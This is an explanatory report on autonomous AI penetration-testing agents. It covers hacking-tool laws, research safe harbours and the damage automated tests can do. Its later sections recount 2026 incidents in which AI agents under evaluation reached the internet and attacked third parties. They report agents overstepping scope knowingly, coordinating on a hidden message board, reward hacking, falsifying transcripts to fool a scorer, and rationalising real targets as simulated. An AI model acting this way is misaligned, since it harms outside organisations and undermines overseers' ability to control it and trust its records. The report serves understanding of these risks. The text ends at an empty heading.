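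Court officials and the testers also disagreed about what the contract allowed. The officials said they had not meant to allow physical break-ins or entry outside normal hours, according to the Iowa Capital Dispatch (2023). The testers replied that the contract called for "physical attacks", including lockpicking. In their later lawsuit, the plaintiffs' *Statement of Facts* (2026) described the request as covering three of five sites, including the Dallas County courthouse. A law firm that the court officials hired to investigate concluded that there had been misunderstandings, the Associated Press (2019) reported.

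The burglary charge was a felony punishable by up to five years in prison. Prosecutors eventually dropped the charges, and the two men sued the sheriff (KCCI, *Two men sue Dallas County sheriff for negligence, false arrest, defamation*). The case ended on 21 January 2026, when the defendants agreed to pay $600,000. The testers' lawyer blamed a "turf war" between the sheriff and the state courts (Diaz, 2026, *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard*).

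The settlement favours De Mercurio and Wynn, who say it confirms that their work was authorised, but no court ruled on whether the state could consent to a break-in at a county building. The case also concerned burglary, so it sets no precedent for hacking law. It is still a warning for anyone testing a network in which one organisation uses systems that belong to another. The testers had a written contract and a client who vouched for them by telephone, but they spent a night in jail because someone else claimed to speak for the owner.

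### Laws on tools

Making or publishing an attack tool can be an offence even if its maker never attacks anything. The main international rule is Article 6 of the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, a 2001 Council of Europe treaty that the United States and many other countries outside Europe have joined. Under it, members should criminalise making, selling or distributing a program designed or adapted primarily for committing computer crimes, if the person intends someone to use it for such a crime. The article's second paragraph excludes tools made for other purposes, "such as for the authorised testing or protection of a computer system".

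A researcher who publishes an autonomous agent for permitted testing is therefore outside Article 6, even if criminals could use it just as well. Article 7 of the EU directive is similar. To protect people who make security testing tools, its preamble requires direct intent that the tool be used for an offence.

Section 202c of Germany's Criminal Code, which took effect in 2007, punishes preparing a data offence by making, obtaining or distributing a program whose purpose is to commit one. The penalty is up to two years in prison. Security researchers feared that the law could cover almost any scanner. In 2009 the Federal Constitutional Court dismissed complaints from a security company's director, a university teacher and a computer user, because the law did not put their ordinary work at risk. The court explained that the developer must have made or modified the program intending it to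 be used for crime, and that this intention must be outwardly apparent. It is not enough that the program could be used for crime. A general testing agent would normally fall outside the law, but an agent sold with a routine for encrypting victims' files and demanding a ransom would not.

Section 3A of the British Act is riskier for publishers. One of its offences applies only to someone who intends the tool to assist a crime, but another covers anyone who supplies a tool "believing that it is likely to be used" in one. The section contains no express exception for authorised testing. The Crown Prosecution Service reduces this risk in its guidance by asking prosecutors to consider, among other things, whether the tool is widely available and has a substantial legitimate use.

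An autonomous agent could make that question harder to answer. Using an old exploit library well takes considerable knowledge, so many of its users were always likely to be security professionals. An agent that needs only an address and an instruction could attract many people who could not carry out an attack by themselves. Publishing such an agent on an open website, without checking who downloads it, might give prosecutors evidence of what the publisher believed. There is no obvious reason to think a court would convict an ordinary researcher on this basis, but the British offence leaves more room for the argument than the German one.

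The CFAA has no general offence of making hacking tools. Paragraph (a)(6) covers trafficking in passwords and similar information for getting into computers, but only if the person acts knowingly and with intent to defraud. A publisher who worked with an attacker could also face a conspiracy charge. Otherwise, publishing an agent in the United States is mostly lawful.

Export controls govern where a tool can be sent. In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate controls on weapons and sensitive technology, added rules on "intrusion software", which is roughly software designed to evade monitoring or defeat a computer's protections in order to extract data or make a program run outside instructions. The rules cover systems for generating, controlling or delivering such software, but not the software itself. An agent that writes exploits and launches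 them at targets may well count as such a system.

Members put these controls into their own laws, with exceptions. In 2017 they exempted technology that people exchange to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to attacks. American rules in force since 2022 allow many exports without an individual licence, but not if the exporter knows or has reason to know that the recipient will use the tool without the system owner's permission. The controls also generally don't cover software that anyone can freely obtain. A company may therefore need a licence to sell an autonomous agent privately to one foreign customer, while a researcher usually doesn't need one to release a similar agent publicly.

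Laws on hacking tools do little to keep autonomous agents in sandboxes, because in most cases a researcher may legally write an agent and publish it online. The legal risk begins when someone uses it against a computer.

### Protection for good-faith research

Many researchers look for flaws without permission and report what they find. In a 2020 survey by the CyberUp Campaign, which lobbies for reform in Britain, 80% of security professionals worried about being prosecuted for doing their jobs, according to Computer Weekly. Governments and companies have responded with safe harbours, which are promises or rules that protect these researchers if they meet stated conditions. None of the main ones was written for unsupervised programs.

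Under a policy the US Justice Department revised in May 2022, prosecutors should decline a CFAA case if the evidence shows that the defendant did, and intended to do, good-faith security research. The researcher's sole purpose must be to test, investigate or correct a flaw, the work must be "carried out in a manner designed to avoid any harm", and the findings must be used mainly to improve security. Looking for flaws to extort money from the system's owner does not qualify.

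The policy doesn't require a person to type each command, so using an agent doesn't disqualify a researcher. But the researcher would have to show that the work was designed to avoid harm. That claim would be plausible for an agent that could only check for one known flaw and then stop, but much less so for one that ran unattended overnight on strangers' systems with a full set of attack tools.

The policy gives even a careful researcher limited protection. It is guidance for federal prosecutors and creates no right that a defendant can enforce in court. It does not bind state prosecutors, who can bring charges under their states' own hacking laws, and according to Mondaq it has no effect on civil suits under the CFAA.

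Portugal has gone further by changing the law itself. Decree-Law 125/2025, issued in December 2025, added an exemption for security research to the country's cybercrime law. It protects people who look for flaws they did not create, with the sole aim of improving security. They may not seek financial gain beyond their normal pay. They must report each flaw immediately to the system's owner and the national cybersecurity authority, and within ten days of the repair they must delete any data they obtained. They may do only what the search requires, and must not disrupt a service or alter data. The exemption rules out several techniques altogether, including denial-of-service attacks, password theft and malware.

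These conditions are strict but clear for an ordinary researcher, but an unsupervised agent could break them within minutes. An agent that finds a password file on a server will often try the passwords elsewhere, and many agents install a small program on each machine they capture. A researcher in Portugal could perhaps rely on the exemption if technical limits kept the agent to detection and a person handled the reports. Nothing in the exemption suggests that it would cover someone who sent out a full attack agent, even with good intentions.

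Britain still has no such defence. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at a "statutory defence" for researchers who find and share vulnerabilities, the CyberUp Campaign reported. TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 18* (2026) records that in February 2026 the opposition proposed a clause that would have required ministers to review the need for one. In the King's Speech of May 2026, the government then included reform of the Computer Misuse Act in its plans for a National Security Bill, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site.

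The plans may disappoint researchers. Jen Ellis, a policy consultant who advises the government, told The Record that the proposal was "much narrower" than the defence they had hoped for. DLA Piper (2026) quotes the government as aiming to help "cyber security professionals" secure computer systems, but that aim doesn't specify what their software may do by itself. The reforms were still only planned in July 2026, and police expected one of them, new orders restricting suspected hackers, to take effect in late 2027 or early 2028.

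Bug-bounty programmes, such as those XBOW's agent took part in on HackerOne, offer more dependable protection. The system's owner invites outside testers and publishes terms for testing, so a researcher who follows them has permission in advance and doesn't have to rely on a prosecutor's restraint. Many programmes also promise not to sue. HackerOne offers standard wording in which an organisation agrees to treat good-faith research as authorised and to waive conflicting terms of service.

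An owner can extend this permission to agents, but many owners ban or limit automated scanning. The permission also covers only what the owner controls, so even broad wording would not protect someone who attacks the outside firm that processes payments for a listed website.

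## What damage can an automated test do to a live system?

An automated test can crash a live server, delete records, lock people out of their accounts, expose personal data, leave the target easier to break into, or spread to machines that nobody agreed to test. The owner's permission makes the test lawful but does not prevent this damage. Where computers run machinery, the test can break equipment and could injure someone. Scarfone and colleagues warn in their NIST guide that a system may halt unexpectedly whenever a tester interacts with it directly.

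### Overload and outages

A scan can use up a network's capacity and slow down the machines on it. Each message is small, but a scanner may send messages to thousands of machines, and to thousands of ports (the numbered channels through which programs accept connections) on each one. Lin and colleagues compare the effect of a large scan to that of a denial-of-service attack, which floods a system until it can no longer serve its users. A vulnerability scan usually creates far more traffic than a search for open ports because it has to collect more information from each machine.

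A single malformed message can also crash a program, and testers often send such messages to see how the program responds. Many exploits overwrite part of a program's memory, so an exploit written for a slightly different version may crash the program instead of giving the tester control. *Cochise* (2026), a paper on a research tool for autonomous testing, lists crashed targets among the side effects an agent has to cope with.

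To avoid damaging live systems, Scarfone and colleagues advised testers in 2008 to send specially built messages at night or on weekends. They also advised caution with aggressive scans inside a network, which make disruption much more likely and don't necessarily find more. Many vulnerability scanners include denial-of-service tests, which the operator can often switch off, but an agent that controls the scanner through a command line may be able to switch them on again.

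### Altered data, locked accounts and leftovers

The flaw in Larkfield's search box lets a visitor run database commands, including commands that read or delete the customer table. Even a command meant to be harmless can do damage. A common way to check for this flaw is to add a condition that is always true, such as "or 1 = 1". On a search page, this makes the database return every record instead of one. If the page where customers change their address has the same flaw, the database may give every customer the same address.

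An automated agent can destroy live data within seconds. ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took* reports that in April 2026 a Cursor coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, while trying to fix a mismatch in login details. PocketOS recovered the data, but the outage lasted more than 30 hours. Sumsub (2026) quotes the agent's later explanation that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging copy, though a model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause. Although this agent was not testing security, a testing agent that captures an administrator's password gains the same power to delete data.

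Password guessing can lock accounts, because many systems block a user after a few wrong attempts. Suppose Larkfield's limit is five. A careful agent might try only two passwords on each account, but if eight sub-agents do this without keeping a shared count, they make 16 attempts and lock the account. The account may belong to a program, such as the one that makes the nightly backup, in which case nobody may notice for weeks. Testers can avoid the problem by copying the stored, scrambled passwords and trying to crack them on their own computers. Scarfone and colleagues say this has little or no effect on the live system, but the tester usually needs an administrator's access to get the passwords.

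Personal data can leak even when the test goes as planned. A tester may retrieve a customer's record to prove that a flaw is real, and the record then sits in the tester's logs and screenshots. If the agent runs on another company's language model, the record may go to that company too. Hanstock notes that vendors improve their agents using the results of earlier tests, so an agent might learn about one client's weaknesses and then be used to test a competitor's systems.

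Testers also change the machines they capture. They may install tools, create accounts or open new connections, and anything they forget to remove could help the next intruder. A human tester knows what they created, as Hanstock points out, but after an automated test someone has to work it out from the agent's logs.

Those logs may be incomplete or wrong. Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, describe a run of their own testing system in which the agent confidently reported on files it had never opened. The run had outgrown the model's context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once, so the records of the early phases had dropped out. In their example, the window holds 200,000 tokens (short pieces of text) and standing instructions take up 12,000. If each phase adds 28,000 tokens, the window has room for about 6.7 phases. An agent that created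 an account in the first phase might have no record of it by the seventh, when it is time to clean up. Passing on a 1,500-token summary of each phase instead makes room for about 19 times as many phases, but the summary could leave out a detail such as a temporary account.

### Straying out of scope

An agent may attack a system that its instructions put off limits. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* describes an experiment in which Happe and colleagues told several models to attack only the laboratory's network, but some attacked systems that were explicitly forbidden. Shah, in *AI Pentesting*, writes that agents "will drift eventually", for example by following a link from a staging copy to the production system. Shah was writing for Aikido, which benefits from the warning because it sells a testing product designed to block such requests, but the laboratory experiment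 supports the claim.

Agents have also stayed within their limits on live networks, including in the university trial by Lin and colleagues. Sophos gave a general-purpose agent, OpenClaw, attack tools and access to one of its older internal networks. McKerchar reports in *We let OpenClaw loose on an internal network. Here’s what it found* that the agent kept to its boundaries throughout and produced 23 useful findings. Sophos had filtered the traffic in and out of the network, written the agent's attack procedures itself, and built in a way for staff to approve actions. In the university trial, a person watched every session. Neither result is much evidence of how an agent would behave without such controls.

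Human testers also stray beyond the systems they are hired to test. *Penetration Testing of Industrial Control Systems* (Duggan, 2005) describes a gas utility that hired consultants to test its office network. The consultants carelessly entered a part of the network directly connected to the system that controlled the pipelines. Their test froze the control system, and the utility could not send gas to its customers for four hours.

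### When computers run machinery

Duggan, writing for Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, gives two other examples in which nobody used an exploit. Both involved a ping sweep, which sends a short message to every address on a network to see which machines reply. On one network, a sweep caused a nine-foot robotic arm to swing 180 degrees, even though its controller had been on standby. The person in the room happened to be out of reach. At a computer chip factory, a sweep meant to list the machines on the network froze a production system, ruining $50,000 worth of silicon wafers.

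Industrial controllers are fragile partly because they stay in service for so long. Their processors may be generations out of date, and their networks can be too slow for the traffic a scanner generates. Their software may also contain faults that never appear in normal use, because the controller receives only the few kinds of message its designers expected. Staff can usually restart a crashed office server with little harm done, but a controller crash in a chip factory can ruin a batch of wafers.

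Duggan therefore recommends collecting the same information without sending test traffic to the working system.

| Purpose | Usual method on an office network | Safer method on an industrial network |
|---|---|---|
| Find the machines | Ping every address | Read the records in switches and routers, trace the cables, or listen to existing traffic |
| Find the services they run | Scan their ports | Check on the machine itself, or scan a duplicate |
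| Find weaknesses | Run a vulnerability scanner | Look up software versions in a public database, or scan a duplicate |

Penetration tests normally begin with the methods in the middle column, so an agent trained on ordinary networks is likely to start with them too. Duggan also wants the plant's operators to know about the test and, if the plant can be run manually, to have someone present who can take over.

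The three accidents are at least two decades old and are described in short anecdotes without names or dates, so they show that such harm is possible but not how common it is. However, *Building an Open Source Operational Technology Pentesting Platform* (2026) still warns that unrestricted scans interfere with older devices. It advises testers to agree on checkpoints and get confirmation before going past each one. Reaching an important device is often enough to prove a weakness, without operating it. This advice could conflict with how researchers train and score agents, since many scoring systems give the most credit for taking control.

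### What automation changes

A human tester could cause any of the accidents above, but an agent can work much faster, which leaves people less time to intervene. McKerchar reports that mapping the network's directory of users and computers at Sophos took three hours instead of three days. The PocketOS database was gone in nine seconds, probably before anyone watching could have understood what was happening.

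Some agents also run for hours and do several things at once. Lin and colleagues ran both versions of ARTEMIS for 16 hours, with an average of about three sub-agents working at any time. Other agents in the trial stopped much earlier, one in under 20 minutes, so how long an agent keeps going depends on its design.

A human tester who sees a server struggling will instinctively slow down, but an agent needs a rate limit and a rule for when to stop, as Hanstock explains. Without them, it might increase the load on a failing server. Software often repeats a request that gets no answer, so a server can receive more requests as it slows down. An error message can also be a sign of a security flaw, which gives an agent looking for flaws a reason to send the same input again.

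The number of actions matters too, because small risks add up. Suppose that each action in a test has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing serious harm, and that the actions are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the odds for the next. These figures are illustrative, not measurements. If *p* is the chance of harm from one action, the chance that the action is harmless is 1 − *p*. The chance that *n* actions in a row are all harmless is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one serious accident is:

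1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each action has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing harm, a person who takes 200 actions runs about a 0.2% risk of causing harm, and an agent that takes 17,000 runs about a 16% risk. If the owner runs the agent every month for a year, it takes 204,000 actions and the risk rises to about 87%. To reduce the risk of a single 17,000-action test to 0.2%, the developer would have to make each action 85 times safer, with a 1 in 8.5 million chance of harm.

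Real actions are not independent, which can greatly change the chance that a test does harm. If one network in 100,000 contained a device so fragile that any message would crash it, and all other networks were perfectly safe, each action would still have a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing harm. The whole test would have the same chance, because the first message would show whether the network was fragile. The average number of harmful actions per test would be 0.17, the same as with independent actions, but they would all occur in a very few tests instead of being spread over many.

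Other kinds of dependence make a long or fast test more dangerous. A server may easily handle a thousand requests spread over a day but crash if they all arrive within a second. An agent's mistakes can also come in clusters. If it has wrongly recorded Larkfield's payroll computer as a test machine, it may attack that computer hundreds of times. Actions also differ in risk, since running an exploit is far more dangerous than opening a web page. The formula therefore predicts the risk of a particular test poorly, but it shows why an agent with a human tester's error rate could still cause many more accidents.

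### Two worms and a rush of repairs

Two worms, programs that copy themselves from one machine to another, show how much harm software can do even when it isn't meant to be destructive. Both spread without the machine owners' permission.

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm to show how weak the internet's security was. It broke into Unix machines through flaws in two common programs, by guessing passwords, and by exploiting trusted connections between machines. It did not delete files. Morris tried to limit its spread within each machine by having each new copy check whether another was already running. An administrator could have blocked the worm by faking a "yes" to that check, so Morris programmed the new copy to keep running one time in seven even if the answer was "yes".

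Morris had badly underestimated how often copies of his worm would reach the same machine. About one in seven of these copies would stay, and the extra copies used up processing power until machines became unusable. A common estimate is that the worm infected 6,000 machines, about a tenth of the internet at the time. According to the appeals court that upheld his conviction for releasing it, Morris and a friend sent out instructions for killing the worm, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late. An operator who can stop an agent only through the network under test could have the same problem.

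The Welchia worm of August 2003, also known as Nachi, was written to repair the machines it infected. It got in through the same Windows flaw as Blaster, another worm spreading at the time, then removed Blaster, downloaded Microsoft's patch, and restarted the machine. Its unknown author had also programmed it to delete itself in 2004. But it looked for new machines by pinging huge numbers of addresses, and this traffic overwhelmed networks, disrupting Air Canada's check-in desks and the internal network of the US Navy and Marine Corps. The unscheduled restarts could also interrupt whatever a machine was doing.

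Even repairs that owners choose to make can cause outages if rushed. In November 2026, failures hit several American banks and the National Security Agency's internal network for classified information. Tangermann (2026), in *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*, cites a *Washington Sun* report that bank and agency sources had told Congress that system updates were to blame. AI models were finding serious flaws, and organisations were installing more patches at once than their systems could handle. Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, also links some of the outages to such patches. An automated test that runs perfectly could therefore still contribute to an outage if it leaves staff with hundreds of urgent repairs.

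### The risk of not testing

An owner who refuses a test because it might cause an outage could still suffer one in a criminal attack. Scarfone and colleagues note that testers tend to avoid techniques that disrupt systems, but attackers use whatever they like. For *The State of Pentesting 2025* (2025), Pentera surveyed 500 security executives at large organisations. Among the American organisations, 67% had suffered a breach in the previous two years. Of those that gave details, 36% reported unplanned downtime.

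Nearly 30% of the executives said the risk of outages kept them from testing more often, as did 41% of those at organisations with more than 10,000 employees. Disruption was the main obstacle in the 2023 survey but had fallen to third by 2025. Pentera sells automated testing software, so it has an interest in presenting this fear as outdated. The survey also asked about worries rather than actual outages caused by tests, so it can't show whether testing prevents more downtime than it causes.

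There appear to be no published figures comparing how often human testers, ordinary scanners and autonomous agents cause accidents. A fair comparison would need similar targets, a common definition of an accident, and a count of the tests in which nothing went wrong. Testing firms and their clients have little reason to publish this information. The trial by Lin and colleagues is far too small to provide a reliable accident rate. Two of its agents refused the task, leaving only six runs. All six stayed in scope, but even if those runs were independent and typical, the result would be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with agents straying in as many as 39% of tests.

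Without reliable accident rates, an owner has to give more weight to how much damage a failure could do. Larkfield could make a backup, run the agent on a quiet night in winter, and probably recover by morning if something went wrong. A gas utility has much more reason to test a duplicate of its control system first.

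## What happened when AI models got out of their test environments in 2026?

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and AISI each disclosed that AI models under test had attacked, or tried to attack, third parties that had not consented. OpenAI's models broke out of their isolated environment. Anthropic's and Meta's models had unintended internet access, while AISI had deliberately connected its agents to the internet.

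### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, some of them private. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that OpenAI was running to measure how well its models could attack software. Each task names a known vulnerability in a program, and the agent must write an exploit for it and retrieve a flag. OpenAI wanted to see the models' full ability, so it had switched off the classifiers that block dangerous requests in its products. Some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, but most ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent.

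The agents had no direct internet access, so OpenAI let them install software packages from an internal server that many sandboxes shared. According to OpenAI's August technical report, an agent first wrote a file to this server on 20 April. On 12 May an agent that lacked a file for its task left a note there asking others to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the server into a message board. On 26 May agents used a flaw in the server to reach the internet. Around that time, an OpenAI team noticed that an agent was posting messages and going online without permission.

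On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym gained administrator access to the server. An alarm the next day led staff to the run responsible, and they saw that the agents were using the server as a message board and to reach other machines. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. The agents kept sending so much traffic that the server failed late on 4 July.

Staff investigating the failure found an unauthorised user on the server, took the server offline, rebuilt it, and reported the flaw to its maker. The leaders of the incident response still hadn't understood that agents were coordinating with each other when OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again just after midnight Universal Time on 8 July.

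Some of the agents reasoned that Hugging Face might hold material about their tasks. On 10 July an agent found 14 working logins that users of the site had exposed, and shared them on a new message board. Between 11 and 13 July, agents used logins and exploited flaws in Hugging Face's own systems to run commands on 41 of the workers that process datasets for the live site. They copied four private code repositories and parts of some private datasets. They also stored data in a user's account at another company, which OpenAI doesn't name, and took over an application that a customer of the cloud firm Modal had left open to the internet. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that, according to Modal's technology chief, the agents had not compromised Modal's own platform.

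Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July, without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July an alarm alerted OpenAI that agents were now attacking its own research systems. On 20 July, staff investigating the alarm found Hugging Face logins among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those logins after the break-in, which suggested that both companies were investigating the same intruder. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

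Early accounts differ on when the attack began and how long it lasted, mainly because they count from different points. The Decoder reports Hugging Face's forensic count of roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. That fits the period from 11 to 13 July, when the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems. Counting from 8 July adds three days of preparation. The Decoder also reports that OpenAI took a week or more to realise what its models had done. Based on OpenAI's table of events, the delay was 12 days from the agents' return to the internet, or 55 days from 26 May.

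Much of the trouble came from tasks that may have had no solution. No model had solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks in any of OpenAI's attempts. Those tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An agent that could not finish a task legitimately kept looking for another way, and it was more likely to find the board the longer OpenAI let it work.

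Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched were on the main message board. These 1,200 sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

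OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to copy, but METR describes the motive a little differently. It found that agents had worked out how to calculate the flags within hours of setting up the board, so they hardly needed to steal answers. But they believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked. OpenAI was not using such a scorer, so any agent could have passed by submitting its calculated flag, and the break-in was unnecessary even for cheating.

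### Anthropic's seven runs

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 evaluation runs in which its Claude models could have got online. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review found three incidents across six runs. In each, Claude was attempting a capture-the-flag exercise in an environment built by Irregular, a testing company. Anthropic had told the model in its prompt that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. The prompt also put no limits on where the model could look for the flag.

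In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack an invented company that had the same name as a real one with a website. When the model had trouble reaching the invented company, it attacked the real one, took login details, and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but this never led it to stop. In two, it argued that the real company must be part of the exercise.

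Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry most Python programmers use to install their tools. To open an account there, the model first tried to get money for a phone number, and later found an email service that didn't require one. Early in the run, it wrote that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks said 2026, the correct year. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used login details from that machine to get further into the company's infrastructure.

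The third model, an unreleased one for internal research, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. Later in the run, it identified the machine as real and unconnected with the exercise, and ended the attack.

Anthropic began its review on 23 July, found the three incidents the next day, and notified the companies on 27 July. It could reach only two of the companies at first, and neither had noticed anything.

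In August, while collecting records for METR, Anthropic found transcripts that the review's AI-run search had missed. They contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abandon its task. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts, had Claude read the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found nothing else as serious. The total is now four incidents in seven runs. The same assessment adds that Opus 4.7 had deleted records at the company it attacked, which the July account had left out.

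### Meta, AISI and an Australian health portal

Meta disclosed a similar case on 5 August. One of its models had hacked another company during a security test, after an error by the testing partner gave it internet access, according to Reuters' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration* (2026). The partner was again Irregular, and Meta's spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026). eSecurity Planet's *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test* reports Irregular's reply that the model had not escaped from a sandbox or done anything sophisticated, and that the breach had the same cause as Anthropic's. An unnamed source told Jyoti Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, that the model, Muse Spark 1.1, had changed the victim's internal systems. Meta has published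 far less than OpenAI or Anthropic, so outsiders can't judge how serious the breach was.

AISI had given its agents internet access for its comparison of two ranges, so its case involved no faulty connection. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine. The team found that an agent had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. Staff stopped every run within about an hour of the alarm, although the behaviour had started three days earlier.

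AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, across 9 of its 43 runs (about one in five), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. These rates may overstate the difference between the models, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents reused accounts it had left behind. AISI found no resulting harm, but it acknowledges that in several cases harm was prevented only by an alert human.

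Another case became public in September, in which the agent's task apparently had nothing to do with hacking. An OpenAI model was researching the cost of public healthcare in Australia when it got into non-public parts of a government portal for Medicare statistics. The breach happened while OpenAI was running training exercises, according to AFP's *Australia PM calls OpenAI health website breach ‘obviously unacceptable’* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* dates the access to 18 June and the notification to 10 September, 84 days later. OpenAI sent the warning to a public inbox.

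OpenAI and the Australian government still disagree about what the model did there. OpenAI says the model saw combined health statistics and the names of internal files. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese says it also wrote files to a government server, which investigators were still examining in late September, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026). Neither has found evidence that the model reached patients' records.

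There may be more cases. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that OpenAI's agents used a German wiki as a message board and that the company kept this quiet for weeks. Tucker (2026), in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, mentions that Google has made a disclosure similar to Meta's, but gives no details.

| Case | Isolation | What the models wrote about their targets | Safeguards | Who noticed |
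|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Agents broke through it | Real, and outside the task | Product safeguards off | Hugging Face; OpenAI made the link a week later |
| Anthropic | Missing by mistake | Simulated, or real but part of the exercise | Cyber safeguards off, safety training kept | Anthropic, in a later search of its records |
| Meta | Missing by mistake | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Irregular, which told Meta |
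| AISI | Internet open on purpose; AISI's own systems stayed sealed off | Mixed, and still under study | Cyber classifiers off | AISI, while the tests were running |
| Australian portal | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | OpenAI, which told Australia after 84 days |

### Rogue AI or operator error?

Journalists often described these models as having gone rogue, while the companies at first talked about faulty set-ups. Anthropic wrote in July that its incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's values. Irregular blamed "human oversight" in its own review, according to Johnson (2026), *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*.

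Plenty of evidence supports the companies' explanation. Anthropic gave its models false information, and OpenAI's staff let a suspicious run continue. AISI had not told its agents what they must not do online, and a mistake in some of its prompts made the challenge look unsolvable by permitted means. Models also behaved differently when the set-up changed. OpenAI later repeated ExploitGym tests with the instructions and software used with its commercial models, and in preliminary results the tendency to attack outside infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. When Anthropic re-ran parts of the Opus 4.7 incident with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

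However, METR's evidence is hard to explain as operator error alone. The ExploitGym instructions did limit each agent to the named vulnerability. The agents wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but joined in anyway because it might help the group. Of 533 agents already active on the message board when the attack started, more than 90% took part. Most of the agents OpenAI launched never used the board, but joining the attack was close to normal for those that had spent hours on it.

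Some agents also tried to falsify the record. At least a fifth of those METR studied showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and about 7% made the log show a different command from the one that had run. A faulty network setting can't explain these cases, although the ones METR found were small trials and the agents' stated aim was always to fool the automated scorer, not people.

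METR's review has limits. OpenAI chose the period it covered, which ended on 13 July, and could remove confidential details. The reviewers had only six days to examine about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, even though agents running on the same model had joined the attack. They could not rule out that it had misled them. Their finding that agents knew they were out of bounds is fairly reliable, because it rests on passages they checked themselves and OpenAI does not dispute it. The exact percentages are less certain.

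Based on what the models had written, Anthropic said in July that Claude attacked real systems because it believed they were simulated. For a later assessment, researchers restarted Mythos 5 at various points in its transcript and altered the evidence it saw. Making it clearer that the internet was real had little effect on the model's actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model that saw single results from the incident, without the history, were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in a way that let it continue, and now describes the behaviour as biased reasoning and recklessness.

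The research model's decision to stop, which Anthropic presented in July as an encouraging sign, also looks less reassuring now because the same model kept attacking in most of the re-runs.

Anthropic then put several models through a replica of the misconfigured exercise. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after writing that their surroundings were simulated, which was true of the replica, so the lower figure is hard to interpret. But the set-up was the same for all of them, so the difference must come from the models. OpenAI's hundredfold drop shows that changing the surroundings can also greatly change a model's behaviour, so neither "rogue AI" nor "operator error" is a sufficient explanation.

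The two explanations also overlap, because developers shape a model's behaviour in training. OpenAI found that its research model had earned rewards for cheating. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing it, but it got access to the hidden original, copied it and received full credit. Such cheating became more common as training went on. Anthropic tested the effect of this kind of training by giving a model 80 exercises that were open to cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked outsiders' systems, while the same model without the extra training did nothing as severe. If flawed exercises taught the agents to ignore limits, the operator had already made a mistake in training, months before anyone misconfigured a network.

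There is little evidence that the models went "rogue" in the sense of pursuing aims of their own. Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned exercise in any of its runs. The OpenAI agents were also trying to pass their tests, but some put their own tasks at risk to gather information for the others, which is odd if they were only trying to score well. METR did not investigate the cause, but one OpenAI researcher suggested to METR that it might be training in which agents learn to work together.

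### What the laboratories changed

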